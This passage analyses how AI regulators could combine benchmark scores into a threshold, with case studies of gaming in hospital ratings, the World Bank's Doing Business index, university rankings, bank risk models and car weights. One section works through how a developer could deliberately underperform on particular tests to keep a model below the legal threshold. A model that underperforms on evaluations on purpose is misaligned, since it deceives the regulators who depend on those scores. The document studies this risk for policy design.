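When a regulator applies the minimum to raw percentages, the hardest test can also determine the score. GPQA-diamond is the hardest of the four tests, and each of the top 13 models in the table has its lowest result there, so the minimum for those models is just their GPQA-diamond result. The regulator could first standardise each result against the average for its test, but GPT-4o mini would still rank above GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini's weakest result would be MMLU-Pro, at 0.29 standard deviations above the average, while GPT-4o's would be mathematics, at 0.14.

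The best use of effort for GPT-4o's developer also depends on the rule. Under the arithmetic mean, a gain of one percentage point on any test adds 0.25 points to the composite score, so the developer should work on whichever test is easiest to improve. Under the geometric mean, the same gain adds about 0.35 points on GPQA-diamond and 0.17 on HumanEval, so GPQA-diamond is the better choice unless it takes more than twice as much effort to improve. If the GPQA-diamond result fell by five points, even a perfect HumanEval result could not make up for it. Under the minimum, only gains on GPQA-diamond raise the composite until that result reaches the mathematics result.

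How well the minimum works as a score depends on how important the hardest skills to improve are. In the example with three skills, suppose a model starts at the same level in all of them and nobody can fake a result. The developer has to raise all three together, because the lowest determines the score. The regulator can then get 98% of the best possible net gain, compared with 79% for equal weights. But if the importance of the skills were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and each took the same effort to improve as before, the minimum would achieve only 41% and equal weights 78%. The developer would have to put a lot of effort into long projects, which would no longer matter much, before it could get any credit for the most important skill.

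### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme has published the Human Development Index since 1990. The index combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person into one number for each country. In 2010, the programme replaced the arithmetic mean of the three components with a geometric mean, so that a poor result in any component would show in the index rather than being offset point for point by a good result in another.

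In *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), the economist Martin Ravallion used each country's published figures to calculate how much annual income per person could fall for each extra year of life expectancy without changing the country's score under the new formula. The amount was about 50 cents in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in Qatar.

The figure is low because the income component is measured from a floor, which was $163 in 2010. Zimbabwe's income per person was $176, so its income component was about 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. A geometric mean responds to proportional changes, and a small rise from such a low level is a large proportional one. By our calculation, a 1% increase in income, or $1.76 per person, would have made up for a fall in life expectancy of about three years, compared with about five weeks under an arithmetic mean of the same components.

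Ravallion objected that a poor country's index could rise with slight economic growth while its health system collapsed. He also found that the index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return. He agreed that a country should not be able to trade the components freely against each other. Rather than return to the old formula, he preferred one by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which transforms each component so that gains count for more where a country is weak, then adds the results.

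His study shows that making a score less compensatory can produce stranger exchange rates between components than the earlier formula did, especially when a component is near zero. It concerns the formula and does not show that any government changed its spending in response.

AI benchmarks have the same problem. In the JRC table, QwQ-32B-Preview got 1.5% on GPQA-diamond, which is three correct answers. Three more would raise its geometric mean by 19%. Doubling its HumanEval score would have the same effect, but that score is already 80.5%, so it can't double. The geometric mean also depends on where zero is set. If the regulator corrects the two multiple-choice tests for guessing, as Epoch AI does, GPT-4o's geometric mean moves back ahead of Mistral Large's, at 52.6% against 51.8%. Leaving the scores uncorrected, which puts Mistral Large ahead, is also reasonable.

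### England's star ratings

England's star ratings had serious consequences for the people running the organisations they covered, whereas the Human Development Index has few direct consequences for the people it describes. From 2001 to 2005, hospitals and other National Health Service organisations received an annual rating from zero to three stars. The rating depended mainly on a few key targets, which for hospitals mostly concerned waiting times. A broader set of measures also counted, but good results on them could not make up for failure on the key targets. Chief executives of organisations with no stars risked losing their jobs, while organisations with three stars gained more freedom from central control.

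In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood compared official figures from before and after the ratings began, and gathered evidence of gaming from inspectors, auditors and a parliamentary committee.

The reported improvements were large. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in hospital emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Ambulance services had been told since 1996 to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but performance jumped only when this became a key target for their star ratings in 2002–03. By the end of that year, even the worst service was reaching nearly 70%. This suggests that the consequences attached to the target made the difference.

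Some of the improvement was false, in that the results rose without the service getting better. Inspectors found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, since the four hours did not begin until the patients came in.

Bristol Eye Hospital put real effort into meeting its target for new patients' waiting times, but it did so by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. New and returning patients competed for the same appointments, and only new patients' waits counted towards the rating. According to evidence given to the parliamentary committee, at least 25 patients lost some of their vision over two years because of the cancellations and delays.

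Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the overall improvement was genuine, because nobody had systematically audited the figures. Patients probably did wait less on average, and they might have waited longer under a weaker system, so it would be wrong to conclude that the ratings failed. But the case shows that a rule that allows no compensation between key targets can still let performance outside those targets get worse.

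### Rules for developers who want a low score

Hospitals wanted more stars, but an AI developer may want a score low enough to avoid legal duties. In that case, a rule that makes it hard to compensate for a weakness also makes it easy to lower the score on purpose. One bad result is enough if the composite is the minimum of the test scores, and a zero on any test makes the whole score zero if it is their geometric mean.

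The tiered version of the JRC proposal sets minimum marks on individual tests, which would make deliberate failure easier. The minimum marks make no difference to the nine models at or above the threshold in the published table, because all nine meet them. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect a developer that wants a low score to underperform on the test that reduces the total most. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 1.78, that test is GPQA-diamond, and the model's result on it would have to fall by about 24 percentage points to bring the composite below GPT-4o's. With the minimum marks in place, a fall of about 12 points in mathematics would be enough.

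A regulator worried about deliberately low scores could instead apply the duties to any model that reaches a high mark on at least one test. A developer would then have to underperform on every test to avoid the duties. This rule would also produce more false alarms. If each of four tests had a 5% chance of wrongly putting a model over its mark, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 19%.

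## How weights are chosen and how easily a verdict flips

A regulator that adds up test results has to decide how much each test counts. It can weight all the tests equally, ask experts how important each one is, or derive the weights statistically from existing results. The JRC proposal leaves all these options open. Hobbhahn and colleagues derive their weights by principal component analysis, but in their simplified version the authority may use nearly equal weights or set its own.

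### Where weights come from

Equal weights can still favor some skills over others, because a skill counts for more when more of the tests cover it. If two of the four tests are about programming, programming makes up half the score.

Experts can correct for that. In one common procedure, each expert divides 100 tokens among the components, giving more to those that matter more. Somebody can explain and defend the resulting judgement, which is useful in a law. But experts may disagree, and developers who argue for a particular weight can use published results to work out whom it would help.

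Weights derived from data avoid that argument by ignoring importance. Suppose a regulator has three academic tests, each with a correlation of 0.6 with the other two, and a cyberattack test with a correlation of only 0.1 with each of them. If the regulator takes the weights from the first principal component (PC1) and scales them to add up to 100%, each academic test gets about 31% and the cyberattack test less than 8%. The cyberattack test gets so little because it measures something the other tests don't, which may be why the regulator included it. A test full of random errors would also get a small weight, so the weight doesn't show whether a test measures a separate skill or is just unreliable.

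The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives less influence to benchmarks that Epoch AI estimates to be noisier. But the index assumes a single general capability, so a benchmark's estimated noise includes any ability it measures that doesn't rise and fall with that capability. A benchmark can therefore lose influence because it measures a separate ability.

Adding a near-duplicate test gives its subject more weight in a composite score, and weighting by the first principal component (PC1) increases that weight further. Suppose a programming test and a mathematics test have a correlation of 0.5, so PC1 gives each half the weight. The regulator then adds a second mathematics test on which every model gets the same result as on the first. Mathematics now counts for 67% of a plain average and 73% of the PC1 score.

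Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, point out that weights from principal component analysis are hard to interpret and to explain to the public, and that few composite indicators use them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development used them in an index of product market regulation but later switched to a simpler method.

### Nominal and effective weight

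A regulator that knows exactly how important each test is may still not get what it wants by using those values as weights in the formula. The weight written in the formula is the test's nominal weight. Its effective weight is how much it influences the differences between composite scores, which depends on the nominal weight, how widely the test's results vary, and how closely they correlate with the results of the other tests.

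Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who rates her staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, giving each a weight of one third. If publications have seven times the variance of each of the other two, and the three are uncorrelated, publications account for 78% of the variance in the final scores.

The dean can remove this imbalance by standardising the three measures, but correlations can create another. Suppose that teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. Holding either teaching or administration fixed would reduce the variance of the final scores by 66% on average, while holding publications fixed would reduce it by only 23%. A researcher could reasonably complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications, although they have equal weights in the formula.

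Paruolo and colleagues propose this expected reduction in variance as a measure of influence. When a component and the composite have a straight-line relationship, it equals the square of their correlation. The researchers applied the measure to six published indices and found large mismatches between weight and influence in most of them. In a 2008 ranking of universities, the ratio of teachers to students had a nominal weight of 20% but only about 9% of the total influence. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a weight of 11% and income 33%, yet holding either fixed would have reduced the index's variance by a little over 80%. The weights were "little more than cosmetic" because all four components ranked countries in much the same way.

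Adjusting the weights often can't repair such a mismatch. For five of the indices, Paruolo and colleagues calculated which weights would give each component the importance the designers had announced. Four of the five needed at least one negative weight, which would have penalised a country or university for doing well on that component. The exception was a sustainability index in which two components were meant to be equally important. Holding one fixed would have removed about two thirds of the index's variance, and holding the other fixed about a tenth. Making them equally important would have required a weight of 41% for the weaker component and 16% for the stronger one.

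The JRC formula has a milder mismatch between coefficients and influence. GPQA-diamond has the largest coefficient, 3.27, but MMLU-Pro has the most influence on the scores. By our arithmetic, holding MMLU-Pro fixed would reduce the variance of the scores by about 77%, compared with 70% for GPQA-diamond.

Effective weights also depend on which models the regulator is comparing. An older measure from psychology divides the variance of a composite into shares that add up to 100%. The shares below are for a plain average of the four JRC benchmarks, first across all 33 models and then across the 14 with the highest scores, which are the nine that reach GPT-4o's level and the five just below it:

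| Benchmark | Nominal weight | Effective weight, all 33 models | Effective weight, top 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 25% | 27% | 11% |
| GPQA-diamond | 25% | 18% | 29% |
| MATH-level-5 | 25% | 27% | 46% |
| HumanEval | 25% | 28% | 14% |

Across the whole table, the four tests have fairly similar influence. Among the top 14 models, however, mathematics accounts for almost half of the differences, because their mathematics scores range from 38% to 95%, while their HumanEval scores range only from 81% to 97%. A regulator that chose equal weights to be even-handed would in practice separate the leading models mostly by mathematics and science.

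Nominal weights still determine how much a developer gains by improving on each test. In the plain average, a point on HumanEval raises the composite score as much as a point in mathematics, even if the leading models' HumanEval scores differ little.

### The JRC robustness tests

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how much their ranking changes by removing benchmarks, removing models and adding random errors to the results. They compared each new ranking with the original using Kendall's tau, which is based on whether each pair of models is in the same order in both rankings. Tau is 1 if all pairs keep their order, −1 if all reverse, and 0 if half reverse. With 33 models there are 528 pairs.

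Removing one benchmark left a tau of 0.91 to 0.93, so 18 to 23 pairs changed order. Removing two left a tau of 0.80 to 0.88. Random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points gave a tau of 0.97, and errors twice as large gave 0.91. The choice of models mattered least, with an average tau of 0.99 after ten were removed at random.

They conclude that the approach is "clearly sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes", though they also call the analysis preliminary and say it has known problems. The conclusion is fair for the ranking as a whole, but it is not enough for a law with a threshold. Who is covered depends on how each other model ranks against GPT-4o, and only 32 of the 528 pairs include GPT-4o.

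Suppose GPT-4o, the reference model, fell from ninth place to last and the other models kept their order. Only 24 pairs would reverse, and tau would be 0.91, about the same as when Hobbhahn and colleagues removed MMLU-Pro. But every model in the table would score at least as high as GPT-4o, so the law would cover all 33 instead of nine.

Nothing so extreme happens in the JRC data, but removing any one benchmark from a plain average does change at least one verdict. The last two columns here are our arithmetic:

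| Benchmark removed | Kendall's tau in the JRC test | Pairs reversed | Models covered by a plain average of the rest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.913 | 23 | 11 | adds Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.928 | 19 | 10 | adds Mistral Large |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.920 | 21 | 7 | drops Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B |
| HumanEval | 0.932 | 18 | 10 | adds Mistral Large |

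Mistral Large is below the threshold when all four tests count, but above it in three of these four cases.

Random errors also matter more near the threshold. If the published coefficients stay fixed, errors of 2.5 points on each result would put Mistral Large ahead of GPT-4o in about 39% of trials, and would put Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, the covered model closest to the threshold, behind GPT-4o in about 26%. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider errors of this size large. But GPQA-diamond has only 198 questions, and a model that can answer 44% of such questions would typically score about 3.5 points above or below that on a set this size. Some of this variation cancels when two models answer the same questions.

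### How the weight on mathematics decides a case

Mistral Large trails GPT-4o slightly in the plain average but beats it in mathematics, so giving more weight to mathematics helps it. If the regulator raises that weight and reduces the other three equally, the scores change like this:

| Weight on mathematics | Weight on each other test | GPT-4o | Mistral Large | Is Mistral Large covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
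| 25% | 25% | 63.80 | 63.45 | no |
| 28% | 24% | 63.15 | 63.14 | no |
| 30% | 23.3% | 62.72 | 62.93 | yes |
| 40% | 20% | 60.56 | 61.88 | yes |

The verdict changes at a weight of about 28.1%. The regulator would also get the last row's result by keeping equal weights but counting the mathematics test twice, so adding a near-copy of that test would bring Mistral Large under the law.

If the weight on mathematics falls below about 19%, Qwen2.5-72B drops under the threshold. The law therefore covers the same nine models only while that weight stays between about 19% and 28%. It would be hard to justify a weight of 25% while ruling out 30% as unreasonable.

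For most models, however, the weights don't matter. Four models beat GPT-4o on all four tests and 17 score lower on all four, so no set of positive weights can change their verdicts. Weights can change the verdicts only on the other 11 models, and for most of those the weights would have to be lopsided. If every test counts for at least 20%, only the verdicts on Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-72B can change. Lowering the minimum to 15% adds Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini.

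A dispute about weights would thus concern a few models near the threshold. But the developers of those models are the most likely to challenge the result, and the regulator would have to defend a weight it could easily have set differently.

### The American hospital star ratings

Weights derived from data can also change without anyone deciding to change them. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the US federal Medicare health insurance programme, gives American hospitals an overall rating of one to five stars. *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating on Hospital Compare Public Input Request* (2019), by YNHHSC/CORE, the agency's contractor at Yale, describes the rating at the time, which combined 57 measures in seven groups. CMS had fixed the group weights at 22% each for mortality, safety, readmissions and patient experience, and 4% each for three groups about the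 process of care.

Within each group, the weights came from a latent variable model, which is based on the assumption that all the measures reflect one hidden quality, such as the safety of care. The model estimated from the data how strongly each measure reflected that quality. A measure generally counted for more if its results rose and fell with those of the others or if it covered more patients.

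In 2018 CMS gave hospitals a confidential preview of the ratings it planned to publish in July, and Rush University Medical Center in Chicago learned that it would fall from five stars to three. Hospital Peer Review's *Medical Center Says CMS Star Ratings Miscalculated* reports that Rush analysed the formula and sent its findings to CMS that May. Rush concluded that one of the eight safety measures accounted for about 98% of a hospital's safety score, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Hospital says CMS star rating system has been wrong for two years*. If that is correct, that measure determined more than a fifth of the overall score, compared with 12% for the three process groups together.

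The dominant measure had also changed. In the first four releases it was PSI-90, a composite of ten patient safety indicators such as sepsis after surgery. Then it became the rate of complications after hip and knee replacements. Becker's Hospital Review's *Rush University Medical Center* dates the switch to the December 2017 release. The American Hospital Association, quoted by the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA), appears to place it in the 2018 preview, which would better explain why ratings changed then.

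CMS disputed Rush's findings. But YNHHSC/CORE acknowledges that one measure sometimes contributed far more than the others in its group, and that some hospitals objected to unexpectedly large shifts between December 2017 and the preview "despite no updates to the methodology". Hospitals' results had also changed, so the weights may not explain every lost star, including Rush's. CMS did not publish the July ratings. In 2019 it asked the public whether to replace the model with fixed weights, such as equal ones, and since the 2021 ratings it has used a simple average of the measures in each group.

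Weights can jump like this in a score made up of four standardised tests, two of programming and two of biology. Suppose programming results have no correlation with biology results. If the two programming tests have a correlation of 0.50 and the two biology tests 0.48, PC1 puts all the weight on programming. If new data raise the biology correlation to 0.52, all the weight moves to biology. The CMS model used a different calculation, but it also relied on correlations among measures that were only loosely related.

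The JRC formula is far from such a jump, because its first component accounts for almost four times as much variance as its second, and a jump is possible only when the two shares are nearly equal. The risk would increase if the regulator added tests of very different abilities or considered only models with similar scores.

### How much weights explain

Disagreements between ratings often have little to do with weights. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies that rate companies on their environmental, social and governance record, and found that they often rate the same company very differently. Agencies may differ in scope, with one considering an attribute, such as lobbying, that another leaves out. They may differ in measurement, using different indicators for the same attribute, such as labour practices. Or they may agree on both and still weight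 the results differently.

Berg and colleagues attribute 56% of the divergence to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weights. They also find that an agency's overall view of a company influences how it measures that company in particular categories.

In the JRC table, the faulty run of DeepSeek-R1 left it below GPT-4o on all four tests, so no choice of positive weights could have put it above the threshold. Correcting the error required running the tests again. A regulator with limited staff would probably prevent more wrong verdicts by checking results than by refining weights.

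But the 6% does not show that weights are harmless. Leaving out an attribute amounts to giving it a weight of zero, so part of the disagreement about scope is also a disagreement about importance. The figure is also an average divergence between whole sets of ratings, and even a small difference can change legal status when the scores fall on either side of a threshold.

### Diversity against stability

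The effect of the weights depends mainly on how much the tests disagree. If every test ranks the models in the same order, any positive weights give that same ranking, and a single test would be enough. When the rankings differ, the composite contains more information than a single test, but the weights determine which models' strengths count most.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured this tension in seven existing collections of tests that average scores. Their measure of diversity is 0 if all tests rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings are as unrelated as random ones. To measure stability, they replaced some of the correct answers in each test with random ones. This narrows the gaps between the models' scores on that test without changing their order, so it affects the composite ranking as reducing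 the test's weight would. They then searched for the combination of these changes that would disturb the overall ranking most.

The more diverse collections were less stable, with a correlation of 0.96 between diversity and the share of pairs that changed order. In GLUE, a set of nine fairly similar language tasks, diversity was 0.16 and the worst case reversed 11% of pairs. In the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tasks range from common sense to mathematics, diversity was 0.82 and the worst case reversed 54%.

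These worst cases allow some tests to lose nearly all their weight. A milder version of the search kept at least half of the answers in every test intact, so no test could lose more than half of its weight relative to another. It still reversed 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and moved one model by about 45 places out of 100. Individual models could also move far in the more stable collections. In GLUE, the worst case reversed only about one pair in nine, but one model moved by 72% of the length of the ranking.

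Zhang and Hardt also examined collections that rank models by how often they beat the others instead of by average score. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions at once. Counting wins violates the condition that a new competitor should not change the order of the existing ones. In one of their examples, two of three models tie for first place across nine tasks. A fourth model then joins and loses to one leader on all nine tasks but to the other on only six. The first leader gains more wins and moves ahead, although neither leader's performance has changed. If a regulator used a threshold based on wins, a company could alter its own legal status by releasing another, weaker model.

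The trade-off is limited as evidence. The search is for the most damaging weights, which a regulator has no reason to choose. The measure of diversity also can't separate real differences in ability from errors, and it counts random scores as perfectly diverse. Zhang and Hardt think that some of the Open LLM Leaderboard's diversity comes from unreliable entries, because almost anyone could submit a model. Better measurement could reduce disagreement caused by errors and make the ranking more stable without losing real diversity.

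In the JRC proposal, Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend benchmarks that are as diverse as possible, including at least one test of long tasks with tools. But their robustness tests used four sets of short problems, and models that do well on one set tend to do well on the others. A basket that followed their advice would measure more of what the regulator cares about, but its verdicts would probably depend more on the weights.

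## What happened when other scores carried legal or financial consequences

When a few answers on one test can decide whether a law applies to a model, its developer has a reason to influence those answers. People being measured want a high score when it brings prestige or money, as it did for England's hospitals, but want to stay below the threshold when crossing it triggers legal duties. An AI developer may have both incentives, because high scores attract customers but can also bring the model under the law.

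A score can also change when the thing it measures has not. Someone can alter the figures that go into the formula, which usually affects one competitor, or alter the formula itself, which affects all of them.

### The Doing Business index

From 2004 the World Bank published a report called Doing Business, which scored countries on how easily a small or medium-sized firm could do things like register, get an electricity connection and pay its taxes. The Bank combined these scores into an index and used it to rank about 190 countries. *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), an outside review for the Bank, cites a count of 681 lending projects, worth $15.5 billion, that relied on the index in some way, for example to justify a loan or monitor its results. *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings* (Sandefur and Wadhwa) reports that Rwanda had a ministry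 devoted to improving its rank.

Alfaro and colleagues report that some governments raised their rank through minor technical changes that took little effort, rather than by cutting red tape, and that in extreme cases they pressured the Bank's staff or its outside contributors. The contributors, mostly lawyers, accountants and other professionals, told the Bank what the rules required and how long each procedure would take. On average across the topics, 14% of countries had only one or two contributors and another 31% had three to five, so an official might have to persuade very few people. The review, as quoted by BusinessWorld, cites reports of "multiple cases" in which governments pressured individual contributors.

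The index was also a weak guide to what firms experienced. Contributors described a hypothetical firm that followed every rule. The Bank separately surveyed real firms about how long it had taken them to get an operating licence. The two measures were almost uncorrelated across countries. They cover slightly different things, so the mismatch doesn't prove gaming, but it meant a government could climb the ranking without its firms noticing any difference.

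### How China kept its rank

The best-documented alteration concerns China. The Bank hired lawyers from WilmerHale to find out how it happened, and their report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), gives an almost hour-by-hour account.

In October 2017, the finished draft of the 2018 edition put China 85th, seven places lower than the year before. Senior Chinese officials had complained about their country's rank, and the Bank was negotiating with its members, including China, over an increase in its capital. According to Machen and colleagues, senior managers pressed the staff to find a way to raise the rank. The staff considered changes to the formula before they touched the inputs:

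| Change considered | What it altered | China's rank | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85 | Staff had approved this version for printing |
| Add Hong Kong's data to China's | Formula | 70 | Management rejected it for political reasons |
| Count only the better of Beijing and Shanghai | Formula | Not given | Staff dropped it because it also raised other countries |
| Change three of China's data points | Inputs | 78 | The Bank published it |

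Using only the better city would have helped every comparable country with two cities in the data. Staff therefore looked for figures that were open to a "reasonable question" and could be changed with the least damage to the rest of the report. One figure concerned a Chinese law on secured loans that experts disagreed about. No other country had this law, so giving China more credit for it did not affect any other country's score. The three changes added almost a point to China's score and returned China to exactly where it had been the year before.

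Publishing the formula would not have exposed the altered figures, because anyone who applied it to the published data would have got the published rank. Each altered figure could also be defended on its own, so a reviewer could detect the alteration only by learning why it was made.

Both kinds of change appear in the 2020 edition. Machen and colleagues found that after a check confirmed Jordan's figures, staff altered Saudi Arabia's so that it would overtake Jordan at the top of a list of the most improved countries. A manager who distrusted Azerbaijan's government had staff leave out its reforms on three topics. He also brought forward a planned change to the scoring of investor protection after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The change also lowered many other countries' scores, and he maintained that the new method was more accurate. Machen and colleagues concede that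 some of his changes were plausibly justifiable and broke only unwritten rules.

Who was responsible remains contested. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time, strongly denied the findings (South China Morning Post, *World Bank review finds ‘pattern of government interference’*). Machen and colleagues found no proof that the Bank's president had ordered any improper change, and they don't accuse Chinese officials of misconduct. But the Bank's own earlier reviews had established that the data contained irregularities.

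Much of the pressure came from inside the Bank, which needed its members' money and sold some of them advice on the rules it scored. Most of the employees WilmerHale interviewed brought up this conflict of interest. Private consultants sold similar advice. According to a post on an LSE blog, at least nine countries received a total of over $100 million in American aid between 2005 and 2019 for projects to improve their business regulations, and the projects correlated with better rankings.

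An authority that scores AI models could face similar pressure. A government might want the authority to spare a national champion, and an outside testing firm might hope to sell other services to the developers it tests. Developers just above the threshold would also lobby over the choice of reference model, since they would gain from a slightly stronger one.

### Chile and the changing formula

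The dispute about Chile concerned the index's formula and began in January 2018, a little over ten weeks after the altered China figures appeared. According to the Center for Global Development, the World Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that political motives had tainted the index, and he apologised to Chile. Chile's published rank had fallen under a socialist president and risen under her conservative successor, though its laws had changed little.

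In a post on his own site, Romer recalculated Chile's rank in *Doing Business* using only the variables available in all five editions from 2014 to 2018. With the method held fixed, Chile fell by five places, compared with 21 to 23 in the published rankings. By this calculation, more than three quarters of the fall came from changes in the method. Romer warned that other fixed methods would give different ranks, though he expected all of them to show a smaller change than the published one. Sandefur and Wadhwa rebuilt the rankings for 2006 to 2018 and also found large swings for Chile that its laws didn't explain, but much smaller discrepancies for most other countries.

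None of this shows that anyone deliberately targeted Chile. Romer soon wrote that he had seen no sign of manipulation, although he called the Bank's handling of his concerns a "whitewash" in an interview published by Malay Mail (2021). The index's former director told Quartz that the claim was "wholly without merit". A reply on a World Bank blog pointed out that an outside review in 2013 had recommended broader indicators, and that the Bank had consulted widely before adopting them.

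The Bank then commissioned an audit. Morck and Shou (2018), in *On the Integrity of the “Ease of Doing Business” Indicators*, checked the raw data and calculations for Chile and twelve other economies in the 2015 to 2017 editions. They found no manipulation and judged that every major change of method had a sound economic reason. They also found that these changes had moved many countries' scores without any change in the countries themselves.

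That audit is good evidence about the editions it covered, but an audit of past scores offers little assurance about the next set. When Morck and Shou finished it in June 2018, the 2018 edition, with its altered figures for China, had been out for more than seven months.

Sandefur and Wadhwa also object that, even if nobody meant to hurt Chile, the staff could see how a new method would change the rankings before they adopted it. If an innocent change had put Chile first, the staff would surely have rechecked it. A method can therefore favour expected results without anyone intending it to, because people check surprising results more carefully.

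The same could happen with AI. Morck and Shou advised the Bank to change its methods as rarely as possible, but an AI regulator can't follow that advice for long, because benchmarks saturate. Each six-monthly revision under the JRC proposal would change some models' positions for reasons unrelated to the models, and the developers who lost out would suspect an ulterior motive.

The World Bank suspended Doing Business in August 2020 after a whistleblower's report. Alfaro and colleagues advised the Bank to keep collecting the data but drop the aggregate index and the ranking, partly because the ranking encouraged outside interference. The 2013 review had also recommended dropping the ranking, but managers had refused because the ranking attracted interest. The World Bank (2021) announced the end of Doing Business as a whole on 16 September 2021, the day after Machen and colleagues submitted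 their findings.

### Columbia's figures

In the Doing Business cases, the measuring organisation altered the figures, whereas Columbia University supplied its own figures to *U.S. News*. The ranking of American universities by *U.S. News* relies largely on unaudited data that they report themselves. Columbia entered the ranking in 18th place in 1988 and had risen to second by early 2022, according to TaxProf Blog's *Columbia Math Professor Questions University’s #2 U.S. News Ranking*.

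The professor in question, Michael Thaddeus, compared what Columbia had told *U.S. News* with other records. Thaddeus (2022), in *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia’s U.S. News Ranking*, found several figures that he could not reconcile. The summary of his *Investigation* gives these two among others:

| | Columbia's figure for *U.S. News* | Thaddeus's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-medical faculty who work full-time | 96.5% | about 74.1% |
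| Students per member of faculty | 6 | 8 to 11 |

The 74.1% came from data that Columbia had reported to the US Department of Education. Thaddeus could catch the discrepancy because the university had reported data on the same faculty to two audiences.

Columbia did not submit data for the next ranking. It said it could not finish a thorough check of its figures by the deadline, as Fortune's *Columbia University ranking scandal raises questions over sky-high value of Ivy League* (2022) reports. In September 2022 it admitted that some of its earlier figures had been wrong. *U.S. News* ranked it anyway, as it does other colleges that send no data, and Columbia fell from 2nd to 18th, according to TaxProf Blog's *Columbia's U.S. News Ranking Plummets From 2 to 18* (2022).

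Columbia's fall of 16 places reflects both corrected inputs and a change in how *U.S. News* calculated its score. No one can separate the two effects using the published ranks, so the fall doesn't measure the size of the exaggeration. For the new score, *U.S. News* used federal data, its own survey of other universities' opinions and, where it had nothing else, "assigned competitive set values". Thaddeus told the *New York Times* that this phrase seemed a decorous way of saying that *U.S. News* had made the numbers up, according to The Daily Beast's *Columbia University Tumbles Down U.S. News and World Report's Rankings* (2022).

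An AI regulator would face the same choice when a provider withheld a result or submitted one the regulator didn't believe. If the regulator fills the gap with an estimate, the verdict may depend on that estimate. The JRC experts filled two gaps in their own table with estimates.

### Banks that estimated their own risk

Regulators require banks to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, against riskier loans. Capital is expensive, so a bank gains from a low risk estimate. Under Basel II, the international rules that Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could use its own statistical models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default, if the supervisor had approved them.

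Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the result in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), using records of individual German loans. Banks moved to the new system one portfolio at a time, so for a while the same bank had some business loans whose capital requirement depended on its own estimates and others that were still under the older rules, awaiting approval. The bank estimated default risk for both groups, but the estimates affected how much capital it needed only for the first.

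Behn and his colleagues found that banks estimated a lower default risk for loans where the estimate counted towards capital requirements, although those loans actually defaulted more often. In a working-paper version, they put the underestimate at 0.5 to 1 percentage point, so if a bank reported a default risk of 2%, about 2.5% to 3% of such loans would have defaulted. The underestimate was larger at banks that had more to gain from it.

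The difference between the two groups is hard to explain as an innocent mistake, with banks building their models in good years and a recession then proving them wrong, because the recession also hit the loans under the old rules. Banks also charged higher interest rates on the loans under the new system, which suggests that their lending staff knew these loans were riskier than the banks reported to the supervisor.

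The comparison within each bank rules out explanations that apply to the bank as a whole, such as a generally optimistic culture. It is less able to rule out differences between the portfolios, because banks had some say in which ones moved first. It also can't show what anyone at a particular bank intended. The case is still the closest parallel to the problem of AI scores, because the banks in effect used one estimate of risk to set their prices and a lower one to satisfy a rule.

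### Cars just over the line

A threshold can distort behaviour even when every reported figure is accurate. Japan sets fuel-economy targets for cars that drop in steps as weight increases. Suppose cars up to 1,250 kg must travel 16 km per litre of fuel, while heavier cars must travel only 13. A manufacturer whose 1,240 kg car travels 14 km per litre can meet the lower target by adding 11 kg instead of redesigning the engine.

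Koichiro Ito and James Sallee, in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018), looked at how many cars there were at each weight. Without the steps, the numbers should change smoothly with weight, so they estimated that smooth curve from the weights away from the cut-offs and compared it with the real market. Cars clustered just on the heavy side of the cut-offs, where the easier target began. When the government introduced a new schedule, the clusters moved to the new cut-offs. Ito and Sallee estimate that the policy made about 10% of cars heavier, by 110 kg on average.

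This is strong evidence that the rule caused the clustering, because there is no engineering reason for so many cars to have those particular weights, or for the weights to shift when the law changes. The method can't identify which cars their makers had altered. The cars really were heavier, so a more careful inspection would have found nothing wrong. The extra weight also undermined the policy's aim, since heavier cars burn more fuel.

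The makers responded by changing a feature that the government had used only to sort cars into classes. AI rules also have such features. The European presumption based on 10,000 business users could give a provider a reason to stop registering them at 9,999. A developer could avoid the American framework by releasing a model openly, if Axios's account of it is accurate. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from an AI developer with an interest in the matter, warns that a threshold on training compute could lead developers to game it instead of reducing risks.

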